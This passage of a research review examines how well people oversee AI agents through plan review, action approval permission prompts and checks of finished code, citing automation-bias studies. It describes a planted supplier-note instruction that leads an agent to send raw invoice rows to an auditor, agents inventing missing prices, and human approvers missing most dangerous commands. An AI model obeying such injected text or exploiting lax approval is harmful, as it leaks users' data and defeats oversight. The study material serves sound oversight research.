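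People do reject some bad advice, however. In an experiment reported in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), participants followed an aid's advice on manoeuvres 75.3% of the time when it was right and 56.6% of the time when it was wrong. They could tell good advice from bad, but not very well. The sensitivity formula used earlier gives a d′ of about 0.5, compared with 1.4 for the careful but fallible approver. In an earlier experiment in the same work, participants also followed good advice more often than bad, but the difference was not statistically significant.

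The experiment showed no sign that making the aid more transparent helped people reject its wrong advice. People who used a transparent version followed wrong advice 60.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for those who used the ordinary version. The difference was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that transparency did harm.

### What training and accountability changed

Accountability can reduce errors, depending on what people are held accountable for. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds.

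Professional pilots responded differently. In a 1998 study of 25 airline pilots, Mosier and colleagues found that accountability imposed by the experimenters had no effect. Pilots who already felt responsible for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. That feeling may not have been the cause, since conscientious pilots might both feel more responsible and check more.

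In another experiment, Skitka and colleagues found that teaching people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Adding a second person didn't solve the problem. Olson, citing similar research, explains that both crew members share much the same picture of the situation, so the second pilot catches relatively few errors. A colleague who reads the same plan on the same screen may likewise add less protection than the shop owner hopes, unless that colleague, like the bookkeeper, knows something the owner doesn't.

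People seem to learn more from experiencing a failure than from hearing about one. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people supervise a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw wrong diagnoses during training later checked more of the relevant information before accepting the aid's advice, though still not everything they should have. A company could train new users the same way, by giving them a few flawed plans before they approve real ones.

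Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) are less hopeful in their major review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They conclude that complacency and automation bias affect both novices and experts, that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. They also argue that some people look at information that contradicts the machine without taking it in, which may be what happened to the pilots who opened the right page and still missed the error. If so, a log showing that someone opened a plan and scrolled to the end is weak evidence that they reviewed it.

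### Disputes over complacency

Some researchers doubt that these experiments show complacency. Moray and Inagaki (2000) point out that nobody can watch everything continuously, so a sensible operator should check a reliable system less often than an unreliable one. If a fault occurs once a month and lasts ten minutes, an operator who has plenty of other work and checks every hour will probably miss it, but may still have divided their time well. To call an operator complacent, a researcher has to show that the operator checked less often than they should have, and a missed fault alone doesn't show that.

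Bahner and colleagues partly answered this objection by comparing how much information people looked at with how much they needed to verify the diagnosis. People checked too little by that standard. But that standard makes sense only if full verification is worth the time, which is true for a nuclear reactor and doubtful for an email draft.

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argue that "complacency" often just renames the failure it is supposed to explain. For example, an investigator sees that a pilot missed a warning, calls the pilot complacent, and then cites complacency as the reason the pilot missed it. This criticism applies more to accident reports than to experiments that vary the automation's reliability or the operator's workload and measure what changes.

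Some experiments have not found the effect. Thackray and Touchstone (1989) expected people to miss conflicts between aircraft after relying on an automated aid in a simulated air traffic control task, but found no clear loss of detection. Parasuraman and Manzey explain this by arguing that complacency appears when several tasks compete for attention. Their explanation fits the single-task result from 1993, but it deserves less weight than a prediction made before the null result.

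For a company designing an approval step, the dispute matters less than it might seem, because the flaw gets through whether a user skips the plan out of laziness or because they have sensibly judged that it will probably be fine. The reason does affect the remedy. A shorter plan would reduce the time and effort that led a rational user to skip it, while telling them to be more careful would not.

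### Repeated security warnings

Most people who use AI agents aren't pilots, but nearly all have spent years dismissing computer messages, and designers of agents expect this habit to cause trouble. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) predicts that agents making thousands of decisions a day would produce so many permission prompts that users would begin "reflexively approving requests". *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) lists how to prevent "meaningless approvals" as an open question.

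Research on security warnings supports part of this prediction. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance and colleagues (2018) used brain scans and eye tracking to measure how people responded to repeated warnings over five days. Attention fell with repetition and recovered only partly overnight. In a follow-up three-week field experiment with permission warnings for phone apps, people heeded the warnings less and less. Warnings that changed their appearance lost their effect more slowly.

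People who pay attention to an approval request may still not understand it. Felt and colleagues (2012) studied the permission screens that Android phones then showed before installing an app, and found that only 17% of participants paid attention to them. In a related survey, only 3% of respondents correctly answered all the questions about what the permissions meant, so attention alone would not have helped most of them much.

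But people do heed some warnings. In a laboratory study of fake websites that steal passwords, Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008) found that 79% of participants shown a warning that interrupted their task heeded it. Warnings that didn't interrupt them had almost no effect. The largest field study, *Alice in Warningland* by Akhawe and Felt (2013), covered more than 25 million warnings in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Users clicked through fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malware and password theft. They clicked through 33% of the warnings about a site's security certificate in Firefox and 70% in Chrome.

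The same people, using the same browser, ignored certificate warnings far more often than malware warnings. This may be partly because certificate warnings are wrong more often. They often appear on harmless sites whose owners have made a technical mistake, while malware warnings are usually correct. *Humans and Automation*, a classic account of how people use automation, explains that designers often cause people to neglect alarms by failing to consider how rare the danger is.

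An alarm that rarely stops safe actions can still be wrong most of the times it sounds, if dangerous actions are rare. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and an alarm catches every dangerous action while wrongly stopping only 1% of the safe ones. Among 1,000 actions, the user will see one true alarm and about ten false ones, so about 91% of the alarms will be false. People who learn to ignore the alarm are right that it is usually wrong, but they will still be harmed when they ignore the one in eleven that is real.

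Habituation is probably only part of the explanation. Reeder and colleagues (2018) asked more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users why they had obeyed or ignored a real warning they had just seen. Their reasons depended heavily on the situation, such as whether they knew the site, and no single reason dominated. A click that looks automatic in a log may therefore have been made for a reason. Conversely, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of people who use AI agents at work, warns toolmakers that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a preference for allowing that kind of action.

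Warnings resemble action approvals more than plan approvals. They are short, frequent and similar to one another, and they interrupt whatever the person was doing. A plan is usually longer, differs from the last one and describes work that the user has just requested. People will probably get used to plans more slowly, but plans that always have the same headings and reassuring last line could lose much of this advantage.

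### How far the results apply to AI agents

The most obvious difference is that airline pilots have years of training, and they still consented to actions they should have refused. Untrained users are unlikely to do better on a task of similar difficulty. But the shop owner's knowledge of the business may partly make up for the lack of training, whereas the pilots had no comparable private knowledge of what a clearance should say.

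Agents can also take a wider range of actions than cockpit automation. A clearance concerns a few quantities, such as altitude, speed and route, which a pilot can compare with a chart or a rule. An agent's plan is open-ended prose that might involve any program on the computer, and two good plans for the same task may have little in common. The pilots failed partly because they couldn't predict what a fairly limited machine would do, so users of agents should find it harder to form useful expectations. An extra action is harder to recognise if the reader doesn't know what a normal plan contains.

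Some research on operators of unmanned vehicles falls between these cases. In six of the studies reviewed in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, people judged proposals from an automated agent. Some chose the best plan for defending a base with land, sea and air vehicles, while others checked whether a drone's plan broke given constraints. These tasks resemble plan approval more than reading an altimeter does. But the operators knew what criteria to apply, such as speed or fuel use, while the shop owner has to think of the criteria as well as apply them.

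A pilot has to decide while the aircraft keeps moving, but a user reviewing an agent's plan to change a database can usually wait until tomorrow. Time pressure was one of the main causes of missed conflicts in Olson and Sarter's experiment, and users can avoid it if they take the time available. Many won't, because they are using an agent to save time, and the pilots in the survey were also more willing to give up consent when they were busy.

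AI agents can also do things that cockpit automation could not. According to Olson, the older systems couldn't sense what the operator wanted, explain their own goals, clear up an ambiguous instruction or show that they were near the limits of their abilities. The flight computer deleted altitude restrictions partly because it couldn't ask whether the new runway was parallel to the old one. An agent can ask the owner whether two customers with the same email address are the same person, and it can explain why it plans to delete the old database. This should make some conflicts much easier to resolve, but only if the agent recognises that there is something to ask about, and its explanation could be wrong or misleading. Cockpit experiments can't show how people would respond to a deceptive plan, because a flight computer that surprises its crew isn't trying to win their approval.

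Green's complaint about asking staff to check an algorithm that outperforms them goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial control rooms. If a computer decides faster than a person can, using more information than the person can handle, the person can't verify each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task".

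Bainbridge also anticipated Mitchell and colleagues' worry about fading skills. *Human control of AI systems* describes operators whose skills have faded as "out of the loop", meaning that they are slow to identify a problem or can't respond properly to it. It gives the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France flight 447 as examples, and argues that the complexity of AI makes the problem more urgent. Approvers risk losing the ability to recognize a good plan. For example, a programmer who has only approved database moves may not notice a missing backup that someone who has planned many of them could see.

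Plan approval avoids some of the difficulty Bainbridge described, because checking a plan can be easier than writing one. How often a reviewer can easily see the flaws depends on the task and on how the agent writes its plan, and experiments with pilots can't measure that.

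## Experiments in which people review an agent's plan

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) studied a situation close to the shop owner's. They showed 248 people an AI agent's written plans for six everyday tasks and asked whether they trusted each plan. Three of the plans were flawed, and most people trusted them. Those who could edit the plans fixed a few of the flawed ones but made some of the good ones worse.

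### Six tasks and four groups

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, in a simulation with no real bill payments or flight bookings. It wrote a numbered plan with up to three levels of detail, then turned each main step into a single action, such as a transfer or a booking.

About half the participants could reword, add, delete or split steps in the plan, and the others had to accept it as written. Within each half, some people approved or corrected every action, and the rest let the agent run by itself. This made four groups of 60 to 64 people, so He and colleagues could separate the effect of editing a plan from the effect of controlling the agent's actions.

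They used three main measures:

- **Plan quality** is a score from 1 to 5, given by the researchers. A plan that misses part of the request scores 1, and one that covers the request but breaks the agent's format rules scores 2. A score of 3 means that a step would lead to the wrong action, and 4 that some details are missing or wrong. A perfect plan scores 5.
- **Calibrated trust** is the share of cases in which people trusted a perfect plan or distrusted an imperfect one. Participants answered yes or no when asked whether carrying out the plan could produce a correct outcome.
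- **Execution accuracy** is the share of tasks that ended with the right result. Harmless extra actions, such as a second flight search, don't count as errors.

The three flawed plans had different faults. In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions under one main step, so the agent bought the euros and never sold the dollars. In the credit card task, the user gave only the last five digits of the card, and the plan had no step for looking up the full number. The plan for a television repair ended with a step for notifying the user, but the agent had no tool for doing so. In the example He and colleagues give, the agent submitted the repair request twice.

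The plans for setting an alarm, booking flights and arranging a trip to Japan were all perfect.

### Most people trusted the flawed plans

The people who couldn't edit the plans show detection most clearly, because they all judged the same plans. The table shows how many of them distrusted each plan, and how the results changed for people who could edit. Each range covers the group that controlled the agent's actions and the group that didn't.

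| Task | Fault in the original plan | Distrusted the original plan | Plan quality, without → with editing | Correct results, without → with editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | Two transactions in one step | 11–20% | 2.0 → 2.3–2.4 | 0% → 10–13% |
| Credit card | No lookup of the card number | 11–21% | 3.0 → 2.9 | 72–78% → 66–75% |
| Television repair | Extra final step | 3–10% | 3.0 → 2.7–2.9 | 42–44% → 36–52% |
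| Alarm | None | 3–6% | 5.0 → 4.3–4.8 | 89–95% → 75–82% |
| Flights | None | 13–16% | 5.0 → 4.6–4.8 | 91–98% → 90–92% |
| Trip to Japan | None | 19% | 5.0 → 4.6–4.7 | 6–23% → 3–22% |

Between 79% and 97% of people trusted a flawed plan, depending on the task and group. Across both groups, people distrusted about 13% of the flawed plans and about 13% of the perfect ones, so their d′ was roughly zero, the same as for the approver who rejected plans at random.

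He and colleagues asked people about the outcome but scored their answers by the quality of the plan, which probably makes people's judgment look a little worse than it was. The flawed credit card plan led to the right result about three-quarters of the time, so trusting it was often reasonable. The plan for Japan was perfect, but the agent usually chose the wrong itinerary, so people had reason to doubt the outcome.

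A fairer comparison uses only the currency task, which always failed with the original plan, and the alarm and flight tasks, which nearly always succeeded. People distrusted about 16% of the currency plans and 9% of the alarm and flight plans. The d′ rises to about 0.3, still far below the 1.4 of the careful but fallible approver in the earlier example.

The faults also tested whether people could predict how the agent would carry out a reasonable instruction, as the pilots' implementation conflicts did. Anyone reading the currency plan would see a step for buying euros and another for selling dollars, with the right amounts. To spot the problem, they had to remember from the tutorial that the agent takes only one action per main step. The results are weaker evidence about whether the shop owner would notice that merging duplicates might combine a married couple into one customer.

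He and colleagues suspect that the plans were convincing because they were well organised and covered most of each request. One participant "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". People who had used language models more tended to trust the agent more, but their trust in the plans did not seem better calibrated.

### What editing did to good and bad plans

Editing helped most in the currency task. Some participants split the overloaded step in two, and the share of correct results rose from zero to 10–13%. People who could control the agent's actions but not its plan never completed both transactions, because they had no way to add the missing action. Reviewing the plan can therefore fix a fault that approving actions can't, though most people who could edit this plan still ended up with the wrong result.

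In the alarm task, by contrast, editing made the plan worse. The user wanted an alarm at 7:30 every weekday morning, except on Thursday, when it should ring at 8:00 in the evening. The original plan was perfect, and editing reduced its average quality to 4.3 in one group and 4.8 in the other. Correct results fell from 95% to 75% when the agent ran by itself, and from 89% to 82% when people controlled its actions. A single bad edit, such as deleting the step that cancels Thursday's morning alarm, would be enough to make the result wrong.

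Editing also reduced plan quality in the flight, travel and repair tasks. Average quality across all six tasks was 3.8 without editing and 3.6 to 3.7 with it. He and colleagues had expected editing to improve both calibration and results, but it did not consistently improve either.

This kind of editing is worthwhile only if enough plans are flawed. When the agent ran by itself, editing made 10 more in 100 currency tasks succeed, but it made 20 more in 100 alarm tasks and 6 more in 100 flight tasks fail. At those rates, between 38% and 67% of plans would need a fault like the one in the currency plan for editing to help as often as it hurt. This is a rough calculation from three tasks, and the loss in the flight task wasn't statistically significant. But it shows how an editing step could do net harm if most plans are already good and users edit them carelessly.

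Controlling the agent's actions helped most with the trip to Japan, where the plan was fine. Correct results rose from 3–6% to 22–23% because some people noticed that the agent had picked the wrong itinerary, a mistake they could not have caught by only approving the plan.

Editing also made the work feel more mentally demanding, rushed and frustrating to the participants, and it made them less confident in the plans. The drop in confidence might have been useful if it had been larger for the bad plans, but their trust was no better calibrated.

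### Why editing is not the same as detecting

Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 edited at least one, but only about 12% of the same people got the right result in the currency task. The high rate of editing therefore does not show that people oversaw the agent carefully.

An edit shows only that someone wanted different words in the plan. The shop owner might reword the first step, delete the comparison of totals to save time, and approve the plan. A log would record two edits, but the agent would still merge the duplicates, and the owner would have removed a useful check. The owner could also notice the merging but leave it alone because they were unsure how to fix it, which would mean they detected a flaw without making an edit.

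People also edit plans that contain no planted flaws. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) built Cocoa, a document editor in which a user and an agent share a plan. They tested it with 16 computer science researchers, who brought open questions from their own projects. The researchers edited 28 of the 86 steps, about a third.

Many of these edits changed the direction of the work. One person deleted a search for papers on self-driving cars because it was a distraction. Others ran a few steps, saw something interesting and rewrote the rest of the plan to follow it up. Participants found the agent easier to steer with *Cocoa* than through an ordinary chat (median ratings of 4 and 3 out of 5), but their ratings of the two systems' usefulness did not differ significantly. In a week-long trial with seven of the same people, participants kept more of the writing and strategic decisions for themselves.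 These results support letting people edit a plan, but they don't show that editing catches mistakes.

People check a plan more carefully when they are told to repair it. For *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, a different team (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 volunteers at an industrial research lab to fix plans that might contain errors. Ten preferred to inspect the plan thoroughly before running it, while three ran it early to see what went wrong. The participants used language models every day and knew that a researcher was watching, but they still checked less as their sessions went on, which lasted between 70 and 171 minutes. By the end, they were accepting plausible results that they would have checked earlier.

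Better editing tools didn't solve the problem. Participants produced slightly better plans with the simpler version than with one that let them ask the model to rewrite a selected part of the plan, or to merge and split steps. A record of edits also reveals little about whether people noticed mistakes. Of the participants' 178 messages, 169 told the model what to change, such as splitting a step, and only nine described what was wrong.

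A person who finds a flaw in a plan may still not get a correct plan back. He, Kim and colleagues tested this without users by giving a model damaged plans and instructions that described the exact repair. When they ran the repaired plans on a set of maths problems, the answer was right 84% of the time if the model had rewritten the whole plan, but only 55% of the time if it had rewritten just the selected part.

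The gap was especially large when the plan lacked a step. Rewriting the whole plan led to the right answer in 86% of these cases, compared with 13% for rewriting a part. When rewriting a part, the model saw only the selected steps and their required inputs and outputs, so it had little information about what the rest of the plan needed. Showing it the full plan raised the success rate of partial rewrites to 38%. The editing tool therefore partly determines whether a correction takes effect, and someone who asks for a change should read the revised plan before approving it.

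### Planted errors in plans for writing

Asking people what is wrong with a plan is a better test of whether they detect errors. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) did this with 214 people and five writing tasks. The researchers planted an error in three of the plans. The plan for analysing product reviews had an incorrect step, the one for reorganising council minutes lacked an essential step, and the one for summarising a news article had irrelevant extra steps. Participants wrote feedback on each plan, and the researchers checked whether it identified the planted error.

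Participants missed errors in the flawed tasks more often than they reported errors in the sound ones. But on the flawed tasks, they saw the plan together with a finished draft that contained the same error, so the experiment doesn't measure how many would have found it from the plan alone.

Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether asking people a question would make them think harder. Before giving a final judgement, some participants identified an assumption behind a step in the plan, some considered what would happen if the most important step failed or changed, and some did both. A control group only clicked "Proceed". The group that identified an assumption missed the fewest errors, and the group that considered a failure or change missed the most. The difference between those two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group.

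A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, gave the opposite results. The odds of accurate feedback were less than half as high for people who identified an assumption as for the control group, and people did *better* on the flawed tasks. Mistakenly reversing the scoring in one of the analyses could produce exactly this pattern. Until someone resolves the conflict, the experiment is weak evidence about whether the question helps and how well people detect planted errors.

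### Errors that arise after the plan

Magentic-UI is a browsing agent from Microsoft that lets users edit its plan before it starts. They can also take over the browser, and they must approve actions that the agent can't undo. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people find Magentic-UI's errors. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. Participants could edit a plan only in the first study.

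Participants in that study ran three tasks at once, because people often do something else while an agent works. Even with the chance to edit the plan and intervene, they ended up with many wrong results:

| Task | Wrong results among completed attempts |
|---|---|
| Put a particular pizza in an online shopping basket | 1 of 9 |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Compare annual passes with daily tickets for an aquarium | 10 of 12 |

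The aquarium task shows why a good plan wasn't enough. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket, so it used an estimate. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price, and only two people noticed.

A plan that told the agent to look up the ticket prices would have been sensible. The agent went wrong when it couldn't find one of them. A user could have added an instruction to stop if a price was missing, but only if they had thought of that possibility. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues argue that many such decisions are impossible to predict at the planning stage, and that asking the user about every one would be too burdensome.

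Participants used the planning stage to add their own preferences. Several also changed their goal after seeing a result, for example by ordering more food once they saw the menu. Some noticed a problem and did nothing about it. One person saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, admitted that this "kinda defeats the point", and trusted it anyway.

The study had no comparison group that worked without an editable plan, and the researchers measured whether the person and the agent together got the right result. It therefore shows that many errors still occur when people can edit the plan, but not how many errors the chance to edit prevents.

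### Three ways to display finished work

In the other two Magentic-UI studies, participants judged whether the agent's answer to a completed task was correct. They could not edit a plan or stop an action. The results are still relevant to plan approval because the displays differed in how much they emphasised the agent's steps, and a plan consists mostly of such steps.

The second study compared three displays. The flowchart showed the main actions in order. The citation display explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. The specification display listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent made. For the aquarium, a requirement might be the correct number of visits, and an assumption might be that the family lived outside the state.

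| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Participants did best with the specification display, but they also took longest with it. Each display had a different set of three tasks, so the specification display's tasks may have been easier. Participants judged wrong answers only 23 times with each display, and the gap between the best and worst displays was six judgements. For some tasks, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct response.

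Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. This suggests that a plan is not a reliable guide to an agent's work, although some people, including some developers, treat it as one. For example, "Visit the official website and find the ticket price" is a reasonable step whether the agent reads the right price, reads the wrong one or makes one up.

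But looking at the process did help people notice missing steps. One task asked for hikes that people with children had recommended. A participant realised that the agent had never checked whether the reviewers had children, and correctly rejected the answer. Seeing the steps seems more useful for finding what the agent left out than what it did badly.

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the specification to Magentic-UI's ordinary record of the work and linked each requirement to the relevant evidence. They compared this display with the ordinary record alone on the same tasks. Accuracy barely changed, at 77% with the new display and 73% without it. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 seconds without it.

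According to counts reconstructed from the published averages, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with the old display and the same number with the new one, though they found errors faster with the new one. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from the right answers, two of which people had wrongly rejected with the old display.

The new display also made people more confident when they were wrong. Participants who missed an error rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, compared with 3.6 with the old one. There were only 11 missed errors in each condition, so the size of this effect is very uncertain. The researchers suggest that green check marks may have contributed. The marks were based on the agent's own record, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met had a reassuring check mark beside it.

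### How far the results apply

These experiments differ in what people reviewed and in whether the researchers knew where the flaws were.

| Experiment | Participants | What they reviewed | Known flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 248 online workers | A plan, then the actions or the result | Yes, in three of six plans |
| *Cocoa*, laboratory study | 16 researchers | A plan for their own project, and its results | No |
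| Ghosh and colleagues | 214 online workers | A plan and a finished draft together | Yes, in three of five plans |
| He, Kim and colleagues | 13 staff at a research lab | A plan and its results | Yes |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, first study | 12 technology workers | A plan, the work in progress and the result | No |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, second and third studies | 12 technology workers in each | Finished work | Yes, some answers were wrong |

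Only the study by He and colleagues measured how many people distrusted a plan with known flaws before the agent had done any work. The best estimate of how well people detect flaws in an agent's plan is therefore based on three flawed plans, all from the same model.

Their participants also lacked the shop owner's main advantage, which was private knowledge to check the plan against. The requests came from an existing set of test tasks for AI agents and didn't involve the participants' own bank accounts or travel habits. The *Cocoa* participants did have that knowledge, but their plans contained no planted flaws. An experiment that planted flaws in plans for people's own work would come much closer to real use.

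The stakes were also low. He and colleagues paid a bonus of five pence for each high-quality plan and each correct result, and participants who made a mistake lost only that bonus. An owner with 6,000 real customers might read more carefully. On the other hand, the owner might be serving customers at the same time, and would probably see far fewer flawed plans than these participants did. He and colleagues also excluded four people who produced more than three low-quality plans, so editing may have done slightly more harm than their results show.

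Most of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. *Cocoa* and the second Magentic-UI study used GPT-4o, and the third Magentic-UI study used GPT-5. A current agent probably wouldn't lose half of a currency exchange because of a formatting rule, so the agents' error rates are out of date. The findings about people may last longer, since newer models also write well-organised plans. Newer models will probably make fewer mistakes, so people will have fewer flaws to miss but also less reason to keep looking for them.

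## Experiments in which people approve actions or finished work

In the two large experiments on reviewing plans, at least half of the plans were faulty, far more than a user of a good agent would see. A 2026 study of action approval used a more realistic rate, with only one dangerous request in each participant's session, and very few participants stopped it.

### One dangerous command per session

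Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in which they had to answer permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. The automated check in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also counted how often the testers and the check disagreed, and the remaining figures in this table were calculated from these counts by subtraction.

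| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command had needed approval from both the testers and the automated check, the testers would have added almost nothing. They caught six of the 116 commands that the check missed, or about 5%.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, but the testers who saw the command early may also have differed from those who saw it late. People who click through prompts quickly probably reach the fiftieth sooner, and Anthropic does not say how it decided when to show the dangerous command.

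Fatigue also explains only a small part of the failure. If the testers had kept up their early rate of 17%, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143, and still missed 874. Turan's simulation assumed that a fresh reviewer catches everything and an exhausted one still catches 20%, but these testers caught only 17% even at the start.

The test environment may have made participants less careful than they would be at work. They were not using their own code, so a destructive command could not destroy anything they valued, and some may have assumed the environment was disposable. But they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which could have made them more careful. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

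More seriously, Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected safe commands, so readers can't calculate how well they told dangerous commands from safe ones. If the testers rejected 1% of safe commands, their d′ would be about 1.2, close to that of the careful but fallible approver in the earlier example. If they rejected 3%, it would be about 0.8. If they rejected safe and dangerous commands equally often, at 13.6%, it would be zero, and their few catches would have been due to chance.

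The study doesn't give a false rejection rate for the automated check either. In March, Anthropic found that an earlier version blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in the company's own traffic. That version also missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had actually attempted, compared with 11% in the August study. The testers' commands may therefore have been easier for the check to recognise than those agents attempt in practice.

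Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. It published the study a week before it made auto mode the default for many customers, and it says in the same article that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (sets of proposed code changes). The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for minor design choices to explain. But the company chose a comparison that suits its product, because such a check is built to catch commands that look dangerous by themselves. The shop's billing program would be a different kind of test, because the command to shut down the old server might look reasonable to a check that had information only about the database move, whereas the owner might remember the program.

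The study also compares the check with people who were mostly not paying attention. In March, Anthropic wrote that for someone who reviews every action carefully, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression". The August result doesn't contradict that. It does suggest that such people are rare, at least among paid testers. (A caption on Anthropic's chart calls them developers, so inexperience with code probably doesn't explain the result.)

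### Approving actions when many are unsafe

Two smaller experiments do report how often people rejected sound actions. In both, people caught far more of the unsafe ones.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who don't work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails, appointments and a trip to the airport. One group of 34 people had to allow or deny each of the assistant's 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass.

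The group blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far and 5.9% of the required ones. This gives a d′ of about 1.8, higher than that of the careful but fallible approver. They took about eight seconds per action on average.

Their decisions varied widely by action. Only 21% let the assistant announce publicly that the user was travelling, but 88% let it call the airport to confirm the flight. Yan counts both as overreach because the task required neither. Many people would be glad of the phone call, so some of the approvals counted as misses were probably sensible. The prompts also described each action in everyday language, and a $25 lounge pass is easier to judge than a line of shell code.

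Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested requests that are harder to judge. In one example, a user asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. An instruction planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into "report.csv", which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains the raw rows.

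Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Twenty saw a conventional prompt with only a short description of the action. They approved 55% of the unsafe requests and 91.7% of the safe ones, for a d′ of about 1.3. Another 20 saw the exact details of the action, the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. They approved 32.5% of the unsafe requests and 87.5% of the safe ones.

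The log made people more suspicious, but it also seems to have helped them tell the requests apart, since their d′ was about 1.6. The median decision took 38.6 seconds with the log, compared with 16.3 seconds with the conventional prompt. The groups were small, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

### Programmers who checked finished code

Someone who reviews finished work can see what the agent produced and often try it out, which should make flaws easier to find than in a one-line prompt. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 people who could program in Python.

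Each participant asked a coding agent to write six short functions for tasks such as adding up a gym member's bills. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two more, a flaw made the code fail an automatic test, and a comment explained the problem. In the other two, the code was wrong but passed the test.

Participants had to pass the test before they could hand in their work, but the instructions warned them that it covered only basic functions. They could read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent for as long as they liked. In the billing task, the silently flawed code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who tried a charge followed by an equal refund would have seen that the balance wasn't zero.

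Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent flaws for which Dissanayake and colleagues had usable results. The rate varied widely between tasks. Nine of 12 people fixed the flaw in the billing task, but only one of 12 fixed a scheduling function that wrongly merged classes when one began just as another ended. An overall detection rate therefore depends heavily on which flaws the researchers planted.

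Most people did check. The researchers traced what happened in each of the 71 cases.

| Stage reached | Cases |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory test | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the flaw | 35 |
| Recognised the flaw | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more participants fixed the flaw in other ways. Participants most often went wrong near the beginning, when they reran the example they already had or told the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. One participant said of the tests, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct".

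In five cases, people had evidence of the flaw but didn't understand what it meant, like the pilots who opened the right page and still missed the error. People had much more trouble detecting flaws in these short functions than correcting them. Once they recognised a flaw, they fixed it 26 times out of 30.

Participants who missed a flaw seldom suspected it. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the flaw. After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how well their solutions had worked. Participants fixed 51% of silent flaws in the second half, up from 28% in the first, but their confidence barely changed.

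Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful. Of the 16 people who fixed one silent flaw and missed the other, ten said they had been more thorough on the one they fixed. But people who generally gave high ratings didn't check more than people who gave low ones, so a company could learn little by asking its staff whether they review carefully.

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent flaw and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time went into repairing and retesting the code, so the figures don't prove that five more minutes of reading would have helped.

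More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent flaws. Beginners fixed about 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People with more experience of AI agents, including those who often delegated long tasks to one, were not clearly better at finding the agent's mistakes.

A visible failure seems to have made people more alert, but only briefly. When a silent flaw came straight after a task with a failed test, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in only one of 11. The second group contained just six people, so this large drop after a single success may not be reliable. The published counts also disagree by one, since elsewhere the paper implies 14 fixes after a visible failure and these two groups account for 13. If the missing fix belongs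 to the second group, that group's rate doubles.

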